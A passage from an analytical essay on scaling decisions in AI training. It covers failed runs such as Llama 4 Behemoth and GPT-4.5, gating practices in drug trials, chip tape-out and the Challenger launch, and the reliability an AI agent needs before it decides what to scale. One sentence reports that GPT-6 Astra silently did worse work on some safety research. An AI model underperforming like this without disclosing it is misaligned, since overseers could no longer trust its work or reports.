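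*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes datasets that ran out near the end of training the 70-billion-parameter version. The mixture drifted from its target and the loss rose slightly. Developers can predict such a shortfall from a source's size and its share of the mixture. For example, a source of 10 billion tokens with a 2% share of a 600-billion-token stage would have to supply 12 billion, so it will run out 83% of the way through.

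The Apertus team also lost part of its prepared corpus when the cluster's automatic deletion policy removed files that nobody had put in permanent storage. The tool that converted checkpoints for evaluation dropped a setting without warning, so the converted models scored worse than the originals, and part of an apparent decline in the model was a measurement error. A developer that stopped or changed a run because of such scores could easily make it worse. Comparing a checkpoint's outputs on the same text before and after conversion would reveal this kind of fault in minutes.

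Some faults waste chip time without harming the model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarises the problems in training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 machines with new Nvidia chips. Fixing a mismatch of number formats in the router sped up training by 13.7%. Loading the data took more than 8 hours at each start because many processes were waiting to access the same files. With eight chips per machine, each start would have left 480 chips idle, wasting over 3,800 chip-hours.

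The most useful evidence on cheaper tests comes from *Plumbline* (2026), which analyses 61 problems in training software. Of these, 32 were silent: training continued without an error message. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed their convergence checks, which usually test whether the loss falls as it should. Comparing each component with a trusted reference was the first method to find 29 of the 32. Twelve of the 61 problems gave the model the wrong tokens or scored it on the wrong ones, and a check of the data found most of these before any training.

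A silent fault affected GLM-5.3-Flash when a run resumed from a checkpoint. The optimizer did not restore its step count, which it needs to set the size of its updates. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. Deliberately stopping and resuming a short run would expose a difference that large.

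Numerical faults are harder to catch in a small test. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post based partly on a conversation with an unnamed expert, relays an account that a rounding fault hampered the original GPT-4 run. In that account, the software added up numbers from many chips in a 16-bit format, which has wide gaps between large numbers. A program that repeatedly adds 1 to a running total in this format gets exactly 1,000 after 1,000 additions, but after 10,000 the total is stuck at 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. A test with few terms could therefore miss a fault that would appear in the full run. The story about GPT-4 is second-hand, but the arithmetic is sound, and the expert expected new faults of this kind at each new scale.

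### Meta's Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the model had 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion, and that it beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta also described a new method for setting hyperparameters and said the settings transferred well across model sizes and training lengths.

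Meta never released Behemoth. By May, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Meta had moved the release from April to June and then to "fall or later", because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Nusca (2025) notes in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. A New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back over poor internal performance. In August, the Times reported that Meta's new AI leadership had abandoned Behemoth and was developing another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

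Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) give the fullest technical explanation in *Meta Superintelligence*, an outside analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They blame four things.

The first is chunked attention, which saves memory by dividing text into blocks. In most layers, a token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, token 8,001 could not attend to anything before it in those layers. A few layers attend to the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think they were not enough for long chains of reasoning. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text evaluations that would have shown this.

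The second is how the model assigned tokens to experts. The usual method, in which the router picks experts for each token, can overload popular experts. Behemoth reportedly began with expert choice, in which the router instead picks a fixed number of tokens for each expert:

tokens per expert = K × T / E

T is the number of tokens in the batch, E the number of experts and K the average number of experts per token. With 128,000 tokens, Behemoth's 16 experts and K = 1, each expert gets 8,000 tokens, so the chips are equally busy. But whether an expert takes a token depends on the competing tokens, including later ones in the same text, which don't exist yet when the model is writing an answer. Meta reportedly switched to the usual method partway through training, and Patel and colleagues believe the switch left the model meaningfully worse than one trained with the usual method throughout.

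They also report that Meta switched its main data source during the run from public web data to its own crawler, before it had tested its cleaning and deduplication at that scale. Finally, they describe competing research directions with nobody to choose between them, and design choices that went into the model without proper ablations.

If this account is right, smaller tests could have caught much of the trouble. Meta could have trained a small model with the planned switch in routing and compared it with one that used the usual routing method from the start. It could have tested the new crawler's data in the same way. It is less certain that small tests would have exposed the weakness in chunked attention. MiniMax found a comparable weakness in sliding-window attention before committing to it, but did so by testing a full-size model on long texts.

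According to a press report quoted by the technology writer Siegler, some staff wanted Llama 4 to remain a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters, but Meta chose a mixture of experts, partly because of DeepSeek's success. Kimi K2, Beam and many other strong models use the same basic design, so Llama 4's specific versions of routing and attention are more plausible causes of its disappointing results.

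### GPT-4.5

OpenAI spent about a year preparing to train GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises a recorded conversation in which the developers described the project. They tested whether each improvement persisted as models grew, and aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. They launched the run with many known problems unresolved, because fixing everything first would have delayed it too long.

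OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was large enough. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same conversation, records that the estimated time to completion started at around two years and shrank as engineers fixed problems. About half of the signs that looked very bad turned out to be harmless.

One bug crashed the job once every 100 to 1,000 steps. The cause was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, and it had received the fewest votes when the team voted on possible causes. Fixing it also removed several symptoms that had seemed unrelated. At one crash per 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step rehearsal would have had a 63% chance of hitting the bug, provided it ran the same rarely used code, which a smaller model might not.

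A measurement mistake may have been more serious. OpenAI tracks progress by how well a model predicts the company's private code, which should not be in the training data. According to Patel and colleagues, researchers saw encouraging signs of generalisation, then realised partway through the run that some of this code had been copied from public sources and the model had memorised it. Searching the training data for the test code before launch would have been a simple precaution. In the later conversation, OpenAI's researchers still called the private code their best test, which fits this account if they had removed the copied parts.

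The finished model was better than GPT-4 at some language tasks but not much better at coding and mathematics, according to press reports summarised in *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025). It was also expensive to use. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already announced that it would be the company's last model without step-by-step reasoning.

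Whether the model fell short depends on what OpenAI had expected. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, told Big Technology that it matched what predictable scaling implied for a model called 4.5. OpenAI uses a whole version number for a hundredfold increase, so half a number is about tenfold. But two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI first intended Orion to be GPT-5.

Testing the loss curve could not have shown whether the model would be worth its price. A more useful comparison was between a pretraining run ten times larger and spending the same money on reasoning with an existing model. OpenAI has not said how much its early reasoning experiments had shown when the run began.

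### What these runs cost

The table separates what developers have disclosed from press reports and estimates. Dollar estimates use $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, as before.

| Run | Source of figures | Compute | Money | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3, restart and debugging | Official | 46,080 chip-hours | Not stated | 7 days |
| | Estimate | | $70,000 to $140,000 | |
| Behemoth | Official | 32,000 chips | Not stated | Not stated |
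| | Press | | | At least 4 months from planned release to abandonment |
| | Estimate | 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 37 million chip-hours | $55 million to $110 million | 48 days of training |
| GPT-4.5 | Official | Several clusters | Not stated | About 2 years for the project |
| | Press | At least two large runs | About $500 million per run | Several months per run |
| | Estimate (Epoch AI) | 86 to 396 million chip-hours | $130 million to $1.2 billion | 90 to 165 days of training |

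The Behemoth estimate assumes that the model trained on 30 trillion tokens. Meta said the overall data mixture for Llama 4 was "more than 30 trillion" tokens but never stated Behemoth's own total. The training time is calculated from the speed Meta reported, 390 trillion FLOPs per second on each chip.

The press figures for GPT-4.5 come from a Wall Street Journal article, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). According to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024; OpenAI released it in February 2025. Sources close to the project said that each run had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI's developers mention several very large "de-risking" runs, meaning tests before the real one. One of the two runs in the press account may have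 been such a test, intended to find new problems.

When a training run disappoints, compute can be the smaller part of the loss. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, trace the rebuilding of Meta's AI organisation to the poor reception of Llama 4. The rebuilding included a $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI, over 100 times the estimated cost of training Behemoth. That investment should not all be counted as a loss, because Meta got a stake in the company. Meta also got some value from Behemoth by using it as a teacher when training the smaller Llama 4 Maverick.

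### Gaps in the record

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the total number of large runs is unknown. Open projects publish their mistakes as a matter of policy, and journalists report on problems at famous companies, but a private company may abandon a run without leaving any public record. When reporters asked about Behemoth, a Meta spokesperson said "We haven't released everything we've developed historically", according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

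Developers may also miss some failures. At least half of *Plumbline*'s silent faults occurred in runs that had passed the usual checks, so some models that count as successes probably trained with similar faults. Without SmolLM2's checkpoints, SmolLM3 could have been one of them, and Hugging Face might have released a mediocre model and blamed the recipe.

Most explanations of these runs come from people with something at stake. Meta's executives reportedly blamed the team that built Llama 4, and the new leadership that abandoned Behemoth had not chosen its design. OpenAI's developers were discussing a product their company was selling. SemiAnalysis sells its analysis, and it presents its diagnosis of Behemoth as a belief. A detailed technical explanation is also hard to check when several things changed during the same run. If Meta switched both the routing and the data source, even its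 own engineers may not know how much each change contributed to the result.

SmolLM3 is much stronger evidence. Hugging Face published the faulty line of code, trained matched models with and without the fault, and found that the difference between them disappeared once it fixed the seeds.

### Judging a decision by what the developer knew

A sound decision can turn out badly, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a decision. In the earlier example, a careful developer adopts a change only if it passes a medium-sized test, and 13% of the changes that pass still fail at full scale. A careless developer adopts every change untested, and 40% of them fail. If half of all developers are careful and half are careless, one failed run raises the chance that the developer was careless from 50% to 76%, while one success lowers it only to 41%. It is better to judge a decision by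 what the developer had tested and what else it could have done with the compute.

By that standard, Hugging Face made a small mistake when it launched SmolLM3 without testing tensor parallelism, and a good decision when it restarted the run. If Patel and colleagues are right that Meta put untested designs into Behemoth, that was a poor decision, and would have been even if the model had succeeded.

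GPT-4.5 is harder to judge. OpenAI had prepared for a year, and its past forecasts of loss had been accurate, so the run was probably a reasonable gamble. But it was much less certain than OpenAI made it sound that lower loss would mean a more valuable model. In April 2024, probably within weeks of the start of training, Altman told students at Stanford that he could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. If OpenAI made a second full attempt after a disappointing first one, that attempt would need a separate justification, and the public record doesn't contain one.

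Such judgements would be easier if developers published a forecast before launch, like the predicted loss that Liang reports for Marin's run. For a commercial model, the forecast should also cover benchmark scores, the likely price and the best alternative use of the chips. If OpenAI had published one for Orion, outsiders would know whether the finished model missed the company's target or only the public's expectations.

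## How drug trials, chip manufacture and spaceflight control large commitments

Drug companies, chip designers and NASA also use cheaper tests to decide whether to take expensive steps that are hard to reverse. All three use gates, points at which a project needs approval to receive its next, larger commitment. Their records show how often projects fail after passing several gates, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how the approval process can go wrong.

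### Drug trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before the company asks a regulator for permission to sell it. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of candidates that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 candidates.

| Stage | Main question | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 |
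| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Does it beat a placebo or existing treatment in a large trial? | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 92% | 67 |

Of the drug candidates that passed the first two phases, 45% failed in the third. In the earlier hypothetical example, only 13% of the changes that passed the medium-sized test failed at full scale. A developer that has never measured its own failure rate has no good reason to assume it is that low.

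A success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), the source of these figures, counts each pairing of a drug and a disease separately. Its overall rate was 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues) instead counts active ingredients at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022, and reports 274 approvals for 2,092 ingredients, or 13%. A drug that fails against four diseases and works against a fifth counts as four failures and one success by the first method, but as a single success by the second. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, reported that success rates across the industry were holding steady.

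### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

A Phase III trial can last for years, and stopping it early can spare patients an inferior treatment. But the more often researchers check the results, the more likely they are to see a difference that isn't there. Trials commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large no more than 5% of the time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when researchers apply this test repeatedly to two equally good treatments:

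| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive at 5% per look | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Early results in a drug trial vary widely because they come from few patients, so a researcher who stops at the first significant difference will sometimes stop on a chance difference. Testing the accumulated data five times at the 5% level gives a false positive 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test includes the patients from earlier ones.

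Pocock applied the stricter threshold to a real lymphoma trial. At the fifth look at the data, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and in 23 of 67 on the other. That difference would be significant at 5% in a single test, but it did not meet the 1.6% threshold for five looks, so he called it interesting but inconclusive.

Other rules divide the risk differently. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three rules for a trial with five looks at the data. Pocock's rule uses the same significance threshold at every look. Peto's uses 0.1% for the first four and 5% for the last. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts very strict and ends at about 4%, so it requires the most evidence early, when the results are least stable. This protection requires little extra data. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale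 A/B testing*, which covers the same problem in online experiments, adding one early look under the O'Brien-Fleming rule raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519.

The company or research team usually appoints an independent board to review interim results and recommend whether to continue the trial. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from stroke patients. The board advised stopping after results from 174 of the 690 planned patients. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone) was 0.4%, below the 1.25% limit for stopping. The estimated benefit hardly changed when the researchers added results from the other patients already enrolled.

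Boards can also recommend stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed. A trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke ended this way with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, when 20.5% of the treated group and 21.6% of the comparison group had recovered well. The stopping limits were not binding, so the board could have considered other evidence. Stopping for this reason doesn't add false positives, but it does end some trials that would have succeeded.

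These habits spread slowly. In a survey that Pocock reported in 1978, investigators had analysed interim results in 33 of 40 cancer trials, yet 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Chip tape-out

Engineers can change a chip design as easily as software until tape-out, when they send the files to a factory. *Chat Debugging* (2026) calls this step final and irreversible, because fixing any fault found later requires a revised design.

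*Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps before tapeout, when the finished design is sent to the factory. Engineers simulate each block of the chip and then the whole design. They can also load the design onto a reprogrammable chip to try it with real software and devices. Large companies use emulators, which are bigger machines that do a similar job. Next come physical layout and the sign-off checks. These test whether the layout meets the factory's rules and matches the intended circuit, whether signals arrive on time, and whether the logic is still the same as in the version the engineers tested.

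*Design Conductor* (2026) reports that verifying a chip design before manufacture often takes over half of total spending. The share is so high because mistakes are expensive. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, which works like a stencil, and a new design needs a full set. In mid-2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* put the cost of a set at over $1 million for 28-nanometre chips, over $10 million at 7 nanometres and towards $40 million at 3. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses about $30 million at 5 nanometres. These figures are estimates. Chipmakers produce most advanced masks themselves, and a former Samsung mask executive says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) that nobody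 knows the price of the newest ones.

Despite all this checking, the first version of a chip rarely works well enough for production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success on first silicon, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives the sample as 320 people, so the 5% represents about 16. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports an earlier fall from a long-run level of about 30% to 24%. However, Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says Siemens changed how it recruited people in 2024, so only the 14.4% and 5% figures are comparable. The study does not establish a cause for the drop. Siemens also sells verification software, so it has an interest in the problem.

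A chip project rarely ends because the first version fails. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four revisions. Each revision takes a few months but needs only some new masks. SemiAnalysis counted 6 revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server chip before it shipped and 12 versions of its successor, Sapphire Rapids, which was still unfinished at the time. Intel could afford the masks, but the delays made it less competitive.

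Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a chip can pass every separate check and still fail when its hardware, software and power control interact. Pezzarossa and colleagues limit the damage from such failures on chips shared by several student groups. They can switch off each group's block separately, so the others can still be tested if one is faulty, and they keep backup designs for blocks that aren't ready by the deadline. They also found that a shared chip needs one experienced person to manage the design freeze and the final submission.

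### NASA's reviews and the Challenger launch

NASA divides a project into phases, with a key decision point before each one. The biggest commitment comes after the preliminary design review, when the agency sets the cost and schedule it promises to meet. A later critical design review checks whether the design is ready to build. On large projects, a standing review board of people from outside the project gives its own assessment. A senior official then decides whether to approve the next phase, ask for more work or end the project.

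NASA held a flight readiness review before every shuttle launch, in which each level of management certified to the next that the hardware was ready. It lost the vehicle in two of 135 shuttle missions. In the first loss, on January 28, 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber O-rings did not seal properly in the cold.

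The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, and one objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent a new rule. Thiokol's managers then talked privately. One told the head of engineering to think like a manager, and they withdrew the company's objection. NASA's managers did not mention the dispute to the officials who made the final launch decision.

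The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, also found that the engineers' analysis had left out most of the relevant flights. They had compared temperatures only among flights with seal damage, and damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. Including the undamaged flights makes the pattern obvious:

| Seal temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
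| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage.

The commission blamed a flawed decision process. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, but had accepted a little more damage as normal after each flight that returned safely with damaged seals. A formal restriction on launching with the seal problem had existed since July 1985, and a manager had waived it for every flight. If Vaughan is right, sending the dispute to more senior officials might not have stopped the launch, since they could have accepted the same standard. The 24 safe flights were also weak evidence of safety, because a run that long had a 70% chance of occurring at the shuttle's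 eventual rate of loss.

### What an AI developer can copy

The easiest practice to copy is setting the decision criteria before the experiment. Suppose a team compares two equally good recipes by training one pair of models, then adding pairs with new seeds until the difference looks significant. This is the same as Pocock's repeated looks. With up to ten pairs and a 5% threshold, the team will wrongly declare a winner 19% of the time. It should fix the maximum number of pairs in advance and use a threshold of about 1% for each test. The same correction does not work for repeated looks at one training run, because later checkpoints share the seed and early chance events of previous ones, whereas new patients provide independent evidence.

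The criteria should also state what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Thiokol's engineers later said they had felt pressure to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. A developer can avoid that reversal by keeping the baseline unless a change meets the written standard, as Reflection AI did with its scaling ladder.

Independent review is harder to arrange, because everyone in a small AI company who understands a training recipe may have helped design it. The company can still give the decision to someone whose own work is not among the proposed changes, and send that person the objections as well as the team's recommendation. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation would not know about the objections, like the top NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986.

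Recording failures takes little effort and helps with every later decision. Schuhmacher and colleagues could calculate a success rate because the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov lists trials of drugs that never reached the market. An AI developer can at least keep a private list of its rejected changes, with the test results, the reason for each rejection and the result of any later retest. If the list leaves out the uneventful cases, it will mislead in the same way as Thiokol's charts.

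### Where the comparison breaks down

A training run is easier to reverse than a launch or a mask set. Engineers can return to a checkpoint and repair the recipe, so they can start with less certainty. In the earlier example, catching failures soon enough to cut the loss from 50 units to 15 would lower the break-even probability of success from 71% to 43%. Chip revisions are therefore a better model for training than Phase III trials, and a developer could reserve time and compute for one restart, as chipmakers do for revisions.

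AI also changes faster than medicine. A benchmark target set in January may be obsolete by June if a competitor has released a much better model. Fixed criteria can still work if the developer decides beforehand who may change them and for what reasons, and records each change before seeing the next result. Boards that monitor drug trials already have some of this flexibility. They can reschedule an interim analysis or let a trial continue after it crosses a futility limit.

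No regulator sets the criteria for a good training recipe, so a company can waive its own rules whenever they become inconvenient, as NASA waived its restriction on the seals. Publishing a forecast, as Marin did, makes it harder to change the rules quietly. A commercial developer that wants to keep its plans secret could instead give the criteria to its board or an outside auditor.

Base rates transfer least well from drug trials to training runs. Citeline has data on thousands of drug programmes, whereas a developer may have completed ten comparable full runs. If seven succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to tell whether the next run's chance of success is above the 71% break-even point. Older runs may also have used different hardware and methods. But the same developer may have tested hundreds of changes on its ladder.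 If 60 of 100 changes that passed one rung also passed the next, the interval would be about 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to help decide which changes to test at larger scale, although it doesn't measure how many would still help in the full run.

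## How reliable an agent must be before it decides

An AI agent is a language model that runs programs, reads the results and chooses its next step without waiting for a person. Agents already write much of the code behind new models and run many of the experiments. Whether an agent should also decide what to scale depends on how often it would be wrong compared with a person, how serious a mistake would be, and how much time and money it takes to keep the person involved.

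### Deriving the bar from the costs

Let e_A be the agent's error rate, e_P the error rate when a person reviews the evidence and decides, L the loss from a wrong decision and r the cost of the review. Delegation is worthwhile if

(e_A − e_P) × L < r

In the earlier example, a change that fails at full scale loses 50 units, where one unit is 1% of the full run's cost. If the agent is wrong one percentage point more often than the person, delegating the decision costs an average of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, so a review that costs 0.1 units is worth keeping. The developer should accept a gap in error rates of at most r/L, the cost of the review divided by the loss from a failure, which is 0.2 percentage points here.

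An agent doesn't need to be as reliable to make decisions about small experiments. For a $300 million run, 0.1 units would pay for $300,000 of reviewers' time. But if a wrong choice on a small rung wastes only $30,000, a one-point gap in error rates costs $300 on average. That is less than the cost of two hours of review at $200 an hour, so the developer should let the agent decide.

If the agent is wrong less often than the person, the left side of the formula is negative, and a reviewer who replaces its decisions does harm on average. (False gos and false stops do different amounts of harm, so each needs its own error rate.) But a less accurate person can still be worth consulting. Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions and the person on 5%, independently. They are then both wrong 0.1% of the time and disagree 6.8% of the time. If a further test that uses 4 units settled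 every disagreement correctly, the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.1%. On average, this would save 0.95 units per decision and use 0.27 units for the extra testing. The benefit disappears if the person misses whatever the agent misses, which could easily happen if they read only the agent's summary.

### Many decisions, few full runs

A full run depends on many choices, and small error rates add up. For each level of reliability, the table shows the chance of getting 50 independent choices all right, and how many decisions an agent must make without an error to give 95% confidence that it is at least that reliable.

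| Reliability per choice | Chance that all 50 are right | Decisions without an error needed as proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

An agent needs to get every choice right only if one mistake can ruin the run. The seeding fault in SmolLM3 forced a restart, but a data mixture a few points off the best one does little damage. The developer can also check the agent's choices before launch. If these checks caught 80% of the errors made by an agent with 99% reliability, all 50 choices would be right at launch 90.5% of the time.

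The last column comes from solving 0.99^n = 0.05, which gives 299 decisions if the agent makes no errors. A single error raises the requirement to 473. A developer that makes four full runs a year would need 75 years to collect 299 decisions about them. After four correct decisions in a row, it could conclude only that the agent's reliability is probably above 47%. Nobody has shown that a human research director is right 99% of the time either, so the developer would ideally compare the agent with the director. That would take even more decisions, about 2,300 by each for an 80% chance of telling 98% reliability from 99%.

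The developer must also know which decisions were right, which is hard because it rarely trains the recipes it rejected. Each new model may also have different faults from the one that built up the record. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

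### Shared mistakes

All these numbers hold only if errors are independent. Suppose 300 correct decisions came from 30 projects with ten decisions each, and errors within a project had a correlation of 0.3. Those 300 decisions would provide as much evidence as roughly 81 independent ones, enough to show a reliability of about 96%.

Asking several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent agents that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority 97% of the time. Three copies of one model, reading the same test results, may be little more accurate than one copy. Using the same model for every project also increases a company's risk of many bad decisions at once. If the model had a 1% error rate across 50 projects, independent errors would rarely cause more than two bad decisions, but completely shared errors would carry a 1% chance of all 50 being wrong.

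### When the agent should hand the decision back

An agent doesn't need the same reliability on every decision if it can tell which ones are doubtful. Let q be the chance that its choice is wrong, and s the share of such errors that a person would correct. The agent should hand the decision back when

q × s × L > r

For the full run, where L is 50 units, r is 0.1 and s is 0.5, it should do so whenever q is above 0.4%. For the small rung, where the loss is $30,000 and a review costs $400, the threshold is 2.7%.

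This works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. An agent that was always 99.9% confident but right only 97% of the time would never hand back a full-run decision for review. Skipping those reviews would save 0.1 units per decision but lose 0.75. There is some evidence of such overconfidence from METR's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The online summary *METR* lists overconfident conclusions, too little testing of hypotheses and poor judgement of ideas among the model's weaknesses. The same model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task.

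A developer needs about a hundred decisions to check whether an agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, but thousands to check the same for 99.6%. The developer should therefore add fixed rules for expensive decisions. These could require the agent to hand back any decision where two measures rank the recipes differently, the change affects something the tests didn't cover, or engineers couldn't undo the result.

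### What developers delegate now

In September, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and made the scaling decisions. The company sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. That share is a poor measure of the agents' influence, because a decision to launch a run takes one sentence and the code for it takes thousands of lines. People had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is a better sign of how much help the agents still needed.

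OpenAI published newer figures in November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises:

| Type of task | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% from August to mid-October |
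| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% from August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. None of these figures is the error rate in the formula. Engineers often notice when a coding task has failed and can try again, but a wrong scaling decision can go unnoticed for months. Monitoring a run provides evidence about whether to continue it, but does not settle the decision.

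Agents are already starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had silently done worse work on some safety research, so an agent's error rate can depend on what the work is for.

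Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also places the human advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a public measure of how much of a lab's AI research and development AI does. Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The measure weights tasks by human working time, and a scaling decision takes few hours, so the result would be almost the same whether people or AI made all the scaling decisions.

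Anthropic also tested judgement more directly by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on an unproductive path and asking Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, was 51%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would win more often than not only if over two thirds of researchers' choices were weak. Even then, following the model might not lead to better results overall, since a few choices may matter far more than the rest.

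Google DeepMind appears to have published less about who commits its large runs. Its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, but it is about science in general and treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest problem for policymakers and funders. Outsiders can check little of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

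### Can speed make up for weaker judgement?

Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to interpret ambiguous results. Some people think it is the real bottleneck in AI research and will be hard to automate. They assume that compute limits the number of large experiments, and that ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. They also assume that researchers learn to predict these failures mainly by watching large runs, and that there are too few of these runs to teach an agent much. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment.

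Others think that agents can make up for poor research taste by quickly running many experiments that need little compute. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. On this view, agents would speed up research a great deal even if they never developed good taste. The argument depends on the assumptions that most useful improvements are small, that tests needing little compute can identify them, and that mistakes are easy to fix.

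The researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* accepted parts of both views. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could learn more from the same compute by designing better experiments, choosing better projects and testing at smaller scale. Designing better experiments and choosing better projects are both forms of taste.

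A hypothetical example shows how many bad changes the low-compute tests would have to filter out. A human team proposes 100 changes, of which 10% are good. An agent proposes 1,000, of which 2% are good. Both use a test that passes 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones.
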